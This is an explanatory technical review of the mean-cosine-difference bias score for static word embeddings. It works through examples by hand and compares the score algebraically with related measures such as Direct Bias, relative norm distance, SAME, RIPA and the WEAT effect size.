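# Cosine-difference bias scores for static word embeddings: definition, assumptions and comparison with related measures

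## Word vectors, cosine similarity and the two uses of a bias score

A cosine-difference bias score measures how much more strongly a word is associated with one social group than another in a body of text. A program first gives every word in the text a vector, a list of numbers, so that words with similar uses get similar vectors. The researcher then takes a word such as "nurse" and subtracts its average similarity to a group of words for men (he, man) from its average similarity to a group of words for women (she, woman). A positive score means "nurse" is closer to the female words, and a negative score means it is closer to the male words. The subtraction works for other contrasts too. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, applied it to "african" against "european" and to "rich" against "poor".

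Several related measures apply other formulas to the same vectors. Valentini and colleagues chose the difference of cosines for its simplicity and remarked that similar measures had given similar results, citing only one study, by Garg and colleagues in 2018. If the results do depend on the formula, two careful researchers could draw opposite conclusions about nurses or engineers from the same text.

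### How a program learns the vectors

A static word embedding is a table that gives each word in a vocabulary one fixed vector. The idea behind it goes back to linguists of the 1950s, who noticed that words with similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Embeddings*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, illustrate this with the word "ongchoi". Someone who has never seen the word, but reads that ongchoi is delicious sautéed with garlic and superb over rice, and who has read much the same about spinach and chard, will guess that it is a leafy green. (It is water spinach.)

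The most direct way to represent a word's surroundings as numbers is to count how often each other word in the vocabulary appears within a fixed window, such as four words on either side. The resulting vectors have tens of thousands of entries, nearly all of them zero. The embeddings that researchers use for bias scores are much shorter, usually between 50 and 1,000 numbers, and only the relations between these vectors have a clear meaning, not the individual numbers.

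Skip-gram with negative sampling, part of the software package word2vec, replaces the counting with a guessing task. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, introduced negative sampling to avoid a costly calculation over the whole vocabulary. The program gives each word two random vectors to begin with, a target vector *w* for the word itself and a context vector *c* for the word as somebody else's neighbour. Then it moves through the text. On reaching "apricot" in the phrase "tablespoon of apricot jam", it pairs "apricot" with a true neighbour, "jam", and also with *k* noise words drawn at random, perhaps "Tolstoy" and "matrix". It estimates the probability that a word is a true neighbour as σ(*c* · *w*), where the dot product *c* · *w* multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and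 σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) squeezes that sum into the range from 0 to 1. Finally it shifts all the vectors involved a little, so as to reduce the loss

L = −[ log σ(c_jam · w) + Σ log σ(−c_noise · w) ],

where the sum runs over the noise words. "Apricot" thereby moves towards the context vector of "jam" and away from those of "Tolstoy" and "matrix". Mikolov and colleagues found 5 to 20 noise words useful for small texts and 2 to 5 enough for large ones. They also skipped many occurrences of very common words, because almost every word turns up near "the" and the program learns little from seeing it again. At the end the user keeps the target vectors, or adds the two vectors of each word together.

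GloVe, by contrast, begins with a full table of counts. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, argued that the informative quantity is a ratio. In a corpus of six billion words they found "solid" 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" only 0.085 times as likely, whereas for "water" and "fashion", which do not separate the two, the ratio was close to one. Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so GloVe looks for vectors that satisfy, as nearly as possible,

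w_i · c_j + b_i + b_j = log X_ij,

where X_ij is the number of times word *j* occurs near word *i* and the *b* terms are adjustments for each word. The program minimises the squared error over all pairs that occur at least once. Pairs with fewer than 100 co-occurrences get less weight, since small counts are noisy. One consequence bears on bias scores: subtracting one word's vector from another's leaves a direction that roughly encodes which words are likelier near the first than near the second, and this is as true of "she" and "he" as of "ice" and "steam".

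FastText, an extension of word2vec, builds a word's vector by adding vectors for the word and for its letter sequences (such as "whe" and "her" in "where"), so it can produce vectors even for words missing from the training text. The three methods are more alike than their procedures suggest. Jurafsky and Martin cite a 2014 proof by Levy and Goldberg that skip-gram implicitly fits a transformed table of counts, even though it never builds such a table.

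### Words that never meet

Linguists distinguish two kinds of association between words. Two words have a first-order association if they tend to occur near each other, as "wrote" and "book" do. They have a second-order association if they have similar neighbours, as "wrote" and "said" do, whether or not they ever appear in the same sentence.

Word vectors capture the second kind because skip-gram training compares each target vector only with context vectors, never with another target vector. A writer will normally use either "oculist" or "eye-doctor", so the two words seldom occur together, but both occur near "eye" and "examined". Training on these occurrences moves both words' vectors towards the context vectors of "eye" and "examined", until the two lie close together. Similarly, "nurse" can end up near "she" even if no sentence in the text contains both, provided that the two words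 share enough neighbours.

The width of the context window affects which kinds of words get similar vectors. Jurafsky and Martin cite an experiment in which the words most similar to "Hogwarts", the school in the Harry Potter books, were other fictional schools when the window was two words on each side, but "Dumbledore" and "Malfoy", characters from the same books, when it was five. People who use ready-made vectors inherit this choice, often without considering it.

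A bias score made of cosines is a second-order measure, which some researchers consider a weakness. *Measuring Societal Biases from Text Corpora with Smoothed First-Order Co-occurrence* (2018) reported that estimates of direct co-occurrence measured the bias of a corpus more accurately than vector similarity did, across three kinds of word representation and two text collections. Valentini, Rosati and Blasi (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, found a smaller difference. Their count-based score performed about as well as skip-gram and GloVe on the gender of occupations and first names. They claimed that it was easier to interpret, since a reader can restate the score as a comparison of probabilities and attach a confidence interval to it. Its drawback is that counts provide little evidence about rare word pairs. If "she" and "stonemason" occur together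 twice in a corpus, a count has only those two cases to use, while a vector for "stonemason" draws on every sentence in which the word appears.

### Cosine similarity

To compare two vectors *u* and *v*, researchers nearly always use the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

where |u| is the length of *u*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. A small example from Jurafsky and Martin uses raw counts from Wikipedia, with only three neighbouring words:

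| | pie | data | computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

The cosine of "digital" and "information" is 0.996, and that of "cherry" and "information" is 0.018. The vector for "information" is more than twice as long as the one for "digital", but their cosine is still close to 1 because their counts are in nearly the same proportions.

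Cosine similarity divides by the vectors' lengths because the plain dot product favours long vectors. Frequent words tend to have long vectors, so without the division they would look similar to everything. Many programs normalise each vector in advance by dividing every entry by the vector's length, which keeps its direction and makes its length one. The dot product of two normalised vectors is their cosine. The squared straight-line distance between them equals 2 − 2cos(u, v), so distance gives no new information, and the word with the highest cosine is always the nearest word. Normalising removes the advantage of length but not every effect of frequency, as the 2022 experiments by Valentini and colleagues showed.

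### Auditing a component, or reading a text

People compute bias scores for two purposes. One is to audit vectors that another system will use. In word2vec vectors trained on news text, Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2016 that the occupation closest to "computer programmer" minus "man" plus "woman" was "homemaker". Jurafsky and Martin write that if a firm used such vectors in a search tool for hiring programmers, the tool could wrongly rank documents with women's names lower. The auditor wants to measure bias in this particular set of vectors, and the training text matters only as a possible cause.

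The other purpose is to study the text. A historian who trains vectors on books from the 1920s, for example, uses them only to learn about what people wrote. Valentini and colleagues place their frequency experiments in this category, and say explicitly that measuring bias in a corpus is a different task from measuring it in language systems.

An auditor and a historian should treat a bias score differently when the vectors depart from the text. According to Jurafsky and Martin, gendered terms come out more gendered in the vectors than in the statistics of the text they came from. An auditor should count that excess in full, because any system that uses the vectors takes it in, but for a historian it is measurement error. Random variation also matters differently to each. Word2vec starts from random vectors and draws random noise words, so two runs on one corpus give somewhat different results,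 and a few unusual documents can shift them further. Jurafsky and Martin advise anyone studying a corpus to train several embeddings on resampled documents and average the results. That average is of little use to an auditor, because the product will contain one particular set of vectors.

### What "bias" means here

In this literature, a bias is a measured association, so "daughter" has a female bias, which is unobjectionable. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar–Postwar Transition* (Sakai, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) likewise defines gender stereotypes as patterns of gendered word associations in language. The occupation with the highest female score in its data is "geisha", a profession that women have practised almost exclusively. The score alone does not distinguish words that are female by definition, or because mostly women do the job, from words that writers treat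 as female out of prejudice.

Jurafsky and Martin distinguish allocational harm, in which a system distributes jobs or credit unfairly, from representational harm, in which a system demeans or ignores a social group. Both definitions concern what a system does to people, but they also count it as representational harm when African-American names lie closer to unpleasant words than European-American names do, even before anyone has built anything on the vectors. Finding out whether a hiring tool or a sentiment classifier built on them treats people differently requires testing the tool itself.

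For those who study texts, removing the bias could remove the subject matter. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026), which compares emotional meaning across cultures, holds that biases in embeddings "are not separate from cultural meaning", but that they can still distort the measurement by giving too much weight to certain social groups, periods or styles of writing. It interprets its results as patterns of languages and populations, not of individual speakers.

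### Static embeddings in 2026

Static embeddings are now old technology for most language tasks. Modern language models compute contextual embeddings, which give each occurrence of a word its own vector, so "mouse" gets one vector in a sentence about cheese and another in a sentence about keyboards. A static embedding uses a single vector that blends both meanings. In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) see new possibilities for cultural research in contextual embeddings, such as measuring how a word's meaning changes with who is speaking.

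Social scientists who want to describe a whole body of text still use static vectors. Plisiecki (2026), in *The Prediction-Measurement Gap*, acknowledges that they are no longer the dominant approach but calls them an unusually good "default substrate" for the scientific analysis of meaning. With one vector per word, a researcher can average a list of words, draw a direction from one list to another, and check the result by looking at which words lie nearby. A contextual model has many layers, with no agreed reason for measuring at one rather than another, and its vectors mix meaning with punctuation, capital letters and sentence structure. Plisiecki also acknowledges that static vectors blend a word's senses and that a few dominant directions tend to distort similarities, though simple corrections exist for the distortion.

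A recent Japanese study by Sakai and colleagues uses the bias score to track change over time. They trained a separate skip-gram embedding for each year from 1900 to 1999 on word sequences from books and magazines, dropped 1999 because the quality of its vectors fell, and scored words for home, work and politics against 20 pairs of gendered words. Home words leaned female throughout, with no significant trend. Words for work and politics leaned male for most of the century, and this lean grew until 1945, then began to shrink slightly. For politics, the postwar slope is 0.000226 a year, or about 0.012 on the cosine scale over 52 years, so even a small error from the choice of formula or word list could matter. The scores also describe printed text, and judging by their names, between 66 and 92 per cent of the books' authors were men, depending on the year.

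## The mean-cosine difference, defined and worked by hand

The bias score takes one line to write down. Let *x* be the vector of the target word, the word whose association the researcher wants to know, and let *A* and *B* be the two context groups, the sets of words that stand for the social groups. The mean-cosine difference is

s(x, A, B) = mean of cos(x, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(x, b) over all b in B.

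A group may contain one word or several dozen, and the two groups need not be the same size because the cosines are averaged within each group.

### Sign, zero and size

Reversing the order of subtraction changes the sign of the score but not its size. In their comparison of gender associations across 25 languages, Lewis and Lupyan (2020) subtracted the male average from the female one, so higher scores meant a stronger association with women. Valentini and colleagues did the same.

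A score of zero means that the two averages are equal, whatever their level. A word with a cosine of 0.5 to every context word scores zero, and so does a word at right angles to all of them. The difference alone therefore doesn't show whether a word is close to both groups. *English colour terms carry gender and valence biases* reports the two similarities separately as well as the difference. "Green", "blue", "brown" and "black" were each closer to the concept of male than 95 per cent of the 100,000 most frequent words in the corpus, and the same was true for the concept of female.

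The size of a score is harder to interpret because cosines have no unit. A score of 0.1 does not mean that "nurse" is ten per cent more female than male, or ten per cent more likely to occur near "she". Scores can range from −2 to 2, but real scores are much closer to 0. Among 4,671 English words, Lewis and Lupyan found an average of 0.01 in vectors trained on film and television subtitles and of 0 in vectors trained on Wikipedia, with a standard deviation of 0.03 in both. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, scored 48,088 words against ten pairs of single words and found an average of −0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.053. A score of 0.1 would be about three standard deviations above the average in the first study and about two in the second.

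Earlier work had not defined a significant change in a score, so Zhang and colleagues used one standard deviation. This threshold is a convention, but it at least depends on the particular set of vectors. Comparing raw scores between sets is risky. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2022), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, plotted scores from two ready-made embeddings and warned readers not to compare the plots because the corpus, vocabulary and training method all differed.

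### A worked example

Suppose an embedding had only two dimensions and contained these vectors:

| Word | Vector | Cosine with "nurse" |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.96, 0.28) | 1 |
| she | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.936 |
| he | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.600 |
| woman | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.800 |
| man | (1, 0) | 0.960 |

All five vectors are invented. Each has length one, so the cosine of any two is their dot product. For "nurse" and "she", it is 0.96 × 0.8 + 0.28 × 0.6 = 0.936. For "nurse" and "he", the second product is negative, so the cosine is 0.768 − 0.168 = 0.600. With one word in each group, the score of "nurse" is 0.936 − 0.600 = 0.336, a female association.

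Adding "woman" to the female group and "man" to the male group changes the female average to (0.936 + 0.800) / 2 = 0.868 and the male average to (0.600 + 0.960) / 2 = 0.780. The score falls by about three quarters, to 0.088, even though the word vectors are unchanged.

This is because, used alone, the new pair "woman" and "man" gives "nurse" a male score of 0.800 − 0.960 = −0.160, while "she" and "he" give it a female score of 0.336. When the groups are the same size, the score is the average of the scores from the separate pairs, which here is (0.336 − 0.160) / 2 = 0.088.

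"She" and "he" are mirror images across the horizontal axis, so they differ only in the vertical direction. "Man" lies on the horizontal axis, so it is not the mirror image of "woman". "Nurse" points mostly along that axis too, which gives it a high cosine with "man" for a reason unrelated to the contrast between "she" and "he". If "man" had been at (0.6, −0.8), the mirror image of "woman", its cosine with "nurse" would have been 0.352, and adding the second pair would have raised the score to 0.392.

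### Where the formula comes from

Turney and Littman used this subtraction before word2vec existed, in their 2003 paper *Measuring Praise and Criticism*, to distinguish words of praise from words of criticism. They added up a word's associations with seven positive words (good, nice, excellent, positive, fortunate, correct, superior) and subtracted its associations with seven negative ones (bad, nasty, poor, negative, unfortunate, wrong, inferior). One version measured association by the cosine between vectors from latent semantic analysis, which compresses a table of words and documents. Dividing that version's score by seven gives the mean-cosine difference.

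Turney and Littman already treated the sign as the direction of the association and the absolute size as its strength. Their method, which they also ran on co-occurrence counts, classified 82.8 per cent of 3,596 hand-labelled words correctly. Accuracy rose above 95 per cent when the method could skip words with scores near zero, which gave them some evidence that size was informative.

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, applied the comparison to gender in word2vec vectors. They subtracted because closeness to one group is weak evidence of bias. "Nurse" is close to "woman", but it is also fairly close to "man", since all three words refer to people, and only a difference between the two distances suggests a bias. They scaled every vector to length one and projected the names of occupations onto the line from "he" to "she".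 In vectors trained on Google News, "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the female end and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" at the male end. They chose the pronouns over "woman" and "man" because the pronouns are frequent and have fewer other senses.

The version with averages comes from work done at about the same time. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) set out to use word vectors in place of people to reproduce the results of the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people sort words into paired categories. They wrote the difference of mean cosines for a single word exactly as above, but only as an intermediate step, because their main test compares two sets of target words.

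In a second test they did score words one at a time, to compare them with facts such as the share of women in an occupation, but they divided the difference by the standard deviation of the word's cosines with all the context words. This normalised score works only with larger groups. With a single context word on each side, the standard deviation is a fixed fraction of the difference, so every word gets a score of the same size, however strong its association.

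Lewis and Lupyan used the difference without the division as a gender score for individual words. Their female group was "female", "woman", "she", "girl", "hers", "her", "daughter" and "sister", and their male group was the eight male counterparts. Caliskan and colleagues had used the same sixteen words for occupations. Valentini and colleagues kept the formula and the sixteen words in their study of undesirable dependence on frequency.

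For the experiments on frequency distortion, by contrast, Valentini and colleagues reduced each group to one word, "she" and "he", and credited that choice to Bolukbasi and colleagues. They wanted to change how often one context word appeared in the corpus and see how the scores changed. With eight words in each group, they could not have traced a shift to any one of them.

### In what sense the score is "Bolukbasi-style"

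With one word per group, the score deserves the label "Bolukbasi-style" for its choice of words and also for its geometry. If all vectors have length one,

cos(x, she) − cos(x, he) = x · she − x · he = x · (she − he),

so subtracting two cosines is the same as taking the dot product of the target word with a single vector, the difference between "she" and "he". Zhang and colleagues noted this equivalence and treated the two scores as one measure throughout their comparison. Responsibly's *Analysis of Word Embedding Bias Metrics*, a page of documentation for an open-source toolkit, takes the same step for larger groups: the score is then the dot product of *x* with the difference between the two groups' average vectors.

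Responsibly, which reimplements the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, scales the difference vector to length one before projecting words onto it. In the worked example, she − he is (0, 1.2), which has length 1.2, so "nurse" would score 0.336 / 1.2 = 0.28 instead of 0.336. This length is also the highest unscaled score any word could reach with this pair. Dividing every word's score by the same positive number changes neither the signs nor the ranking, but the length varies from pair to pair, so anyone comparing the size of scores across pairs needs to know which version produced them.

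Bolukbasi and colleagues' Direct Bias is a different quantity. It describes a whole embedding and requires a list of words that ought to be neutral, such as occupations. Each word's score is the absolute value of its cosine with a gender direction, raised to a power that sets how strict the measure is, and Direct Bias is the average of these scores. The gender direction comes from ten pairs of words, only one of which is she and he. For 327 occupations in the Google News vectors, with the power set to one, Direct Bias was 0.08.

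The absolute value makes a large difference. If two occupations have cosines of 0.1 and −0.1 to the gender direction, their Direct Bias is 0.1, but the average of their signed cosines is zero. A Direct Bias of 0.08 therefore shows that occupations typically lie some way off the neutral point, but it does not indicate whether they lean female or male, and it gives no information about nurses in particular.

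Later papers do not always distinguish the names. Zhang and colleagues use "Direct Bias" for the signed score of a single word against a single pair, which is the mean-cosine difference with one word per group. To justify this, they cite an ambiguity in the original paper, which uses only *she* and *he* in its experiments to identify bias but all ten pairs to remove it. Readers should check whether a "Direct Bias" score uses absolute values before comparing numbers.

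### What the score assumes

Reading the score of "nurse" as the gender association of nurses in a text requires several assumptions. None is exactly true, and how much each one matters depends on the words and the corpus.

The two groups should differ only in the social attribute, because any other difference between them also affects the score. In the worked example, the average of "she" and "woman" minus the average of "he" and "man" is (−0.2, 1), so a positive horizontal component slightly lowers a word's score, whatever the word's relation to gender. Matching the words in pairs helps because subtraction removes what both members share. For example, Bolukbasi and colleagues note that "grandmother" and "grandfather" are both closer to "wisdom" than "gal" and "guy" are. But "babysit" is much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", by a wider margin than for other pairs, and subtraction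 within the pair doesn't remove that difference.

A second assumption is that the groups are symmetrical opposites, with the neutral point midway between them. In the Google News vectors, however, "male" and "female" both lie on the female side of the gender direction, although "female" lies further out. Bolukbasi and colleagues speculated that this may be due to phrases such as "male nurse", in which writers mention maleness because it is unexpected. The assumption is weaker still for ethnicity. They also projected occupations onto the line between "minorities" and "whites", but a minority can be religious or linguistic, so the two words are hardly counterparts in the way that "she" and "he" are. Valentini and colleagues acknowledge that, even for gender, a score with two ends leaves out anyone who is neither a man nor a woman.

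Even a word for human beings in general may not score zero, although people also tend to treat zero as neutral. *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men* compared 30 words for people, such as "individual" and "humanity", with 38 words for women and 36 for men, in vectors trained on more than 630 billion words from the web. The words for people were closer to the words for men than to the words for women. This can be seen as a bias that the score has correctly detected, but it also complicates the reading of every occupation's score, since "engineer" and "nurse" are words for people too and may have some of the same male lean. A researcher who wants to know whether engineers in particular are associated with men might do better to compare "engineer" with "person" than with zero.

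In the English Wikipedia, "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times. Experiments that alter only the word counts show that the bias score picks up some of this gap, although cosine similarity is supposed to reflect how writers use a word, not how often. The gap is itself a fact about gender, but researchers can measure it by counting, and the bias score is meant to capture something else.

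Each word also needs to have one sense, or at least a dominant one, because a static embedding gives it only one vector. "Man", for example, is also an exclamation, a verb and an old-fashioned term for humanity. Turney and Littman paired "poor" with "excellent", whereas Valentini and colleagues paired it with "rich", and in any one embedding both contrasts would have to use the same vector for "poor". For ethnicity, Valentini and colleagues chose "african" and "european" over "black" and "white" because they are less ambiguous. Some first names, such as "Will", are also ordinary words, and when Caliskan and colleagues scored names, they discarded the fifth whose vectors were least similar to those of other names. The target word can also be ambiguous. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that anyone can work as a nurse, but only women nurse a baby. Some of the female association of "nurse" may therefore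 come from sentences about breastfeeding.

The formula gives every word in a group the same weight. In the Wikipedia corpus of Valentini and colleagues, "her" occurs 3,720,408 times and "hers" 5,706 times, but each accounts for one eighth of the average for the eight-word female group. Equal weights keep the most common pronouns from outweighing "daughter" and "sister", but as a result, a badly estimated vector for one rare word can shift the score of every target word.

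## What algebra shows about the score and its relatives

The score gives every word in a group the same weight, so it depends on each group only through its average. *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) uses this to rewrite the score as a projection onto a line. Most of the related measures are also projections, onto the same line or one close to it, so the rewritten form shows where they must agree with the score and where they can differ.

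### The score as a projection

Since a cosine is the dot product of two normalised vectors, averaging the target's cosines over a group gives the same number as averaging the normalised context vectors first and then taking a single dot product. Write â for the average of the normalised vectors in group A, and b̂ for the average in group B. Then

mean of cos(x, a) over A = (x / |x|) · â,

and likewise for B. Subtracting gives

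s(x, A, B) = (x / |x|) · (â − b̂).

Any dot product equals the cosine of the angle between two vectors times both their lengths. Since x / |x| has length one,

s(x, A, B) = cos(x, â − b̂) × |â − b̂|.

Only the cosine depends on the target word. It measures how closely the word's vector points in the direction from the average of group B to the average of group A. The other factor, |â − b̂|, is the distance between the two averages and is the same for every target. In the worked example with four context words, â is (0.7, 0.7) and b̂ is (0.9, −0.3), so â − b̂ is (−0.2, 1), with length 1.02. The cosine between "nurse" and this vector is 0.086, and multiplying it by 1.02 gives the same score as before, 0.088.

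No score can exceed |â − b̂|, because no cosine exceeds 1. With one word per group, this maximum is √(2 − 2cos(a, b)). In the Google News vectors, "she" and "he" have a cosine of about 0.61, so the maximum is about 0.88. "Woman" and "man" have a cosine of about 0.77, so the maximum is about 0.68. A score of 0.2 is therefore 23 per cent of the maximum with the pronouns and 29 per cent with the nouns.

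For larger groups, multiplying out the square gives

|â − b̂|² = (average cosine within A) + (average cosine within B) − 2 × (average cosine between A and B),

where the averages within a group include each word's cosine of 1 with itself. The maximum is high when each group is tight and the two are far apart. Adding a word that has little in common with the rest of its group usually lowers it.

The maximum also depends on the model. Schröder and colleagues calculated |â − b̂| for 25 matched pairs of gender words in ten contextual language models. Nine of the values range from 0.198 for DistilRoBERTa to 1.123 for the large version of BERT. The tenth, 5.206 for XLNet, must be an error, because two averages of unit vectors cannot be more than 2 apart. If the calculation left out normalisation, the other nine values are doubtful too. This dependence follows from the algebra, so it holds even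 if the values are wrong.

### Distance instead of angle

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, the preprint of the study that Valentini and colleagues cited, used straight-line distances. For a single target of length one, their relative norm distance is

r(x) = |x − b̂| − |x − â|,

which is positive when the word lies closer to group A. They add up these values over a list of targets. Because they normalise every word vector and then take a plain average for each group, their group vectors are the same â and b̂ as above.

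Squaring the two distances shows the connection with the score:

|x − b̂|² = 1 + |b̂|² − 2 x · b̂

|x − â|² = 1 + |â|² − 2 x · â

The difference between the two lines is 2s + |b̂|² − |â|². A measure built on squared distances would therefore be twice the mean-cosine difference plus a constant, and would rank all words identically. Garg and colleagues don't square the distances, but a difference of two squares is the difference of the two numbers times their sum, so

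r(x) = (2s + |b̂|² − |â|²) / (|x − b̂| + |x − â|).

The denominator varies little between words. Suppose |â|² and |b̂|² are both 0.5. For a word whose average cosine with each group is about 0.1, the two distances add up to 2.28, and *r* is about 0.88 times the score. For a word with average cosines of about 0.2, they add up to 2.10, and *r* is about 0.95 times the score. Relative norm distance therefore slightly exaggerates the lean of words close to both groups, and two words can swap ranks only if their scores are nearly equal.

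The constant |b̂|² − |â|² can matter more. With one word per group it is zero, because both vectors have length one, and the two measures then always have the same sign. With several words per group it is zero only if the words in the two groups are equally tightly clustered. In the worked example it is 0.90 − 0.98 = −0.08, so a word with a mean-cosine difference of 0.03 would count as female by cosine and male by distance. Adding a constant does not change a correlation coefficient, so even the correlations above 0.95 that Garg and colleagues generally found between the two measures do not show that the measures agree on which words are neutral.

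To compare three ethnic groups, Garg and colleagues subtracted a word's distance to one group from the average of its distances to the other two. The three resulting scores always add up to zero, so a word can lean towards two groups at once if it is far enough from the third. "Mason" was among the ten occupations closest to Hispanic surnames and the ten closest to White surnames.

### Other ways to draw the line

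Sociologists often place words on a "cultural axis", a method that Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans set out in *The Geometry of Culture* (2019). They take pairs of opposites, such as "rich" and "poor", subtract one vector from the other within each pair, average the differences, and project other words onto the result. If all the word vectors have length one, the average difference is â − b̂, and a word's cosine with the axis is its mean-cosine difference divided by |â − b̂|. Both measures then rank words the same way, however the "rich" and "poor" words are paired. Subtracting unscaled vectors gives more weight to long ones, and scaling each difference to length one before averaging gives more weight to pairs whose members are close together. Either choice can change the direction of the axis and the ranking.

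SAME, short for Scoring Association Means of Word Embeddings, also divides by |â − b̂|. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* so that a word's score would range from −1 to 1 whatever the context words. In the worked example with "she" and "he", "nurse" has a SAME score of 0.28, the same as its scaled projection in Responsibly. For a list of targets, SAME is the average of the absolute values. The paper also defines a "skew", which is the average with signs kept, and a "stereotype" score, which measures how widely the words' scores spread around that average. With more than two groups, SAME takes the directions from one default group to each of the others and measures how much of a word's vector lies in the space they span.

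Direct Bias also uses a cosine with a line, but Bolukbasi and colleagues found their line by principal component analysis. If *d* is the difference vector of a base pair and *v* is a unit vector, averaging the differences picks the *v* that maximises the sum of *v* · *d* over all pairs, while principal component analysis picks the *v* that maximises the sum of the squares of *v* · *d*. Both methods find the same line when all the pairs differ in the same direction. Otherwise they can disagree, because opposite differences cancel in an average but reinforce each other when squared, and squaring gives long differences much more weight.

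Schröder and colleagues constructed a case in which the two methods give lines at right angles. For example, suppose group A contains (−1, 2) and (−1, −2), and their partners in group B are (1, −2) and (1, 2). The difference vectors are then (−2, 4) and (−2, −4). Their average is horizontal, but most of their squared length is vertical, so the principal component is the vertical axis. A target at (0, 1) has a mean-cosine difference of zero and a Direct Bias of 1, the highest possible. A target at (1, 0) has a mean-cosine difference of −0.89, as extreme as these groups allow, and a Direct Bias of zero.

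The 2021 paper calls this an extreme case, and it is also debatable whether the target at (0, 1) is neutral. The target lies much closer to group A's word in one pair and much closer to group B's word in the other, and the score is zero only because these differences cancel. Milder versions occur in practice. In the smaller version of BERT, Schröder and colleagues compared the directions of 25 gender pairs and found very low correlations between them. The principal component mostly followed two pairs that differed greatly from the others. After they removed those two, it represented the remaining 23 better. They recommend checking how well the component correlates with the individual pairs before relying on it.

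### Keeping the lengths: RIPA

All these measures ignore how long the target word's vector is. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, argued that length carries information about the text, and proposed relational inner product association (RIPA), which keeps it. With one base pair,

RIPA(x) = x · (a − b) / |a − b|,

calculated on the original vectors. With several pairs, the first principal component of their differences replaces the single difference. RIPA therefore needs matched pairs, whereas the mean-cosine difference accepts any two lists. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) gives this as one reason for leaving RIPA out of some of its tests.

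RIPA is the target's length times its cosine with the difference vector. If the two context vectors are equally long, its sign matches that of the mean-cosine difference, but the ranking can change because longer target vectors get values further from zero. If the context vectors differ in length, the sign can change too. Suppose a target has a cosine of 0.30 with *a* and 0.35 with *b*, while *a* has length 3 and *b* has length 2. The target leans towards *b* by cosine but towards *a* by RIPA, because its dot products with *a* and *b* are 0.90 and 0.70 times its length.

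The case for RIPA rests on how skip-gram works. If training reproduced its implicit table of co-occurrences perfectly, and under some further assumptions about the geometry, RIPA would equal

k × log [ p(x | a) / p(x | b) ],

where p(x | a) is the probability of finding the target near *a*, and *k* depends only on the base pair. That is a PMI score, the count-based measure of how much likelier a word is near one group than near the other, multiplied by a constant. By this standard a word is neutral if it is equally likely near "she" and near "he", which means that its dot products with the two are equal.

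Cosines then introduce an error, because they divide the dot products by the lengths of *a* and *b*, and in these models the squared length of a word's vector is a linear function of the logarithm of the word's frequency. A word with equal, non-zero dot products therefore gets equal cosines only if both context words are equally frequent. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved this for one word per group. They expected the problem to go unnoticed for gender, since pairs such as "man" and "woman" are about equally common in most texts. This expectation is too optimistic for the pronouns, since "he" is more than three times as frequent as "she" in the English Wikipedia. However, the effect on the cosines is much smaller than this ratio, because length depends on the logarithm of frequency.

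Ethayarajh and colleagues also compared the values that the formula predicts from the counts with the values actually found in skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia, averaged over ten base pairs. Negative values are female:

| Word or group of words | Predicted from counts | Found in the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | −0.190 | −1.047 |
| housekeeper | −0.132 | −0.927 |
| doctor | −0.135 | −0.059 |
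| architect | −0.063 | 0.162 |
| 68 stereotyped words, average size | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| 200 randomly sampled neutral words, average size | 0.125 | 0.119 |

The prediction holds well on average for neutral words, but it is far too small for "nurse" and has the wrong sign for "architect". Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the excess for gendered words to second-order similarity, which brings "nurse" closer to female words than direct co-occurrence alone would. They had to estimate two of the model's constants, which makes individual predictions less certain, but the equation that makes RIPA attractive is still least accurate for the words that bias researchers most want to measure.

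Schröder and colleagues replied that the argument concerns co-occurrence in the training text, and that nobody has shown how vector length relates to fairness in use. A program that groups documents by cosine similarity ignores vector length, so cosine is the relevant quantity for someone auditing that program. Ethayarajh and colleagues call a word neutral if it co-occurs equally with both context words, while Schröder and colleagues call it neutral if its average cosine similarity to both groups is the same. A historian reading a text has more reason to prefer the co-occurrence definition.

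### Comparing two sets of targets: the WEAT effect size

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) of Caliskan and colleagues compares two sets of target words, X and Y, such as scientific and artistic terms. Its effect size is

d = (mean score over X − mean score over Y) / (standard deviation of the scores over X and Y together),

where each score is a mean-cosine difference. Since |â − b̂| is a factor in every score, it appears both above and below the fraction line and cancels. For two sets of equal size, *d* always lies between −2 and 2, whatever the context words.

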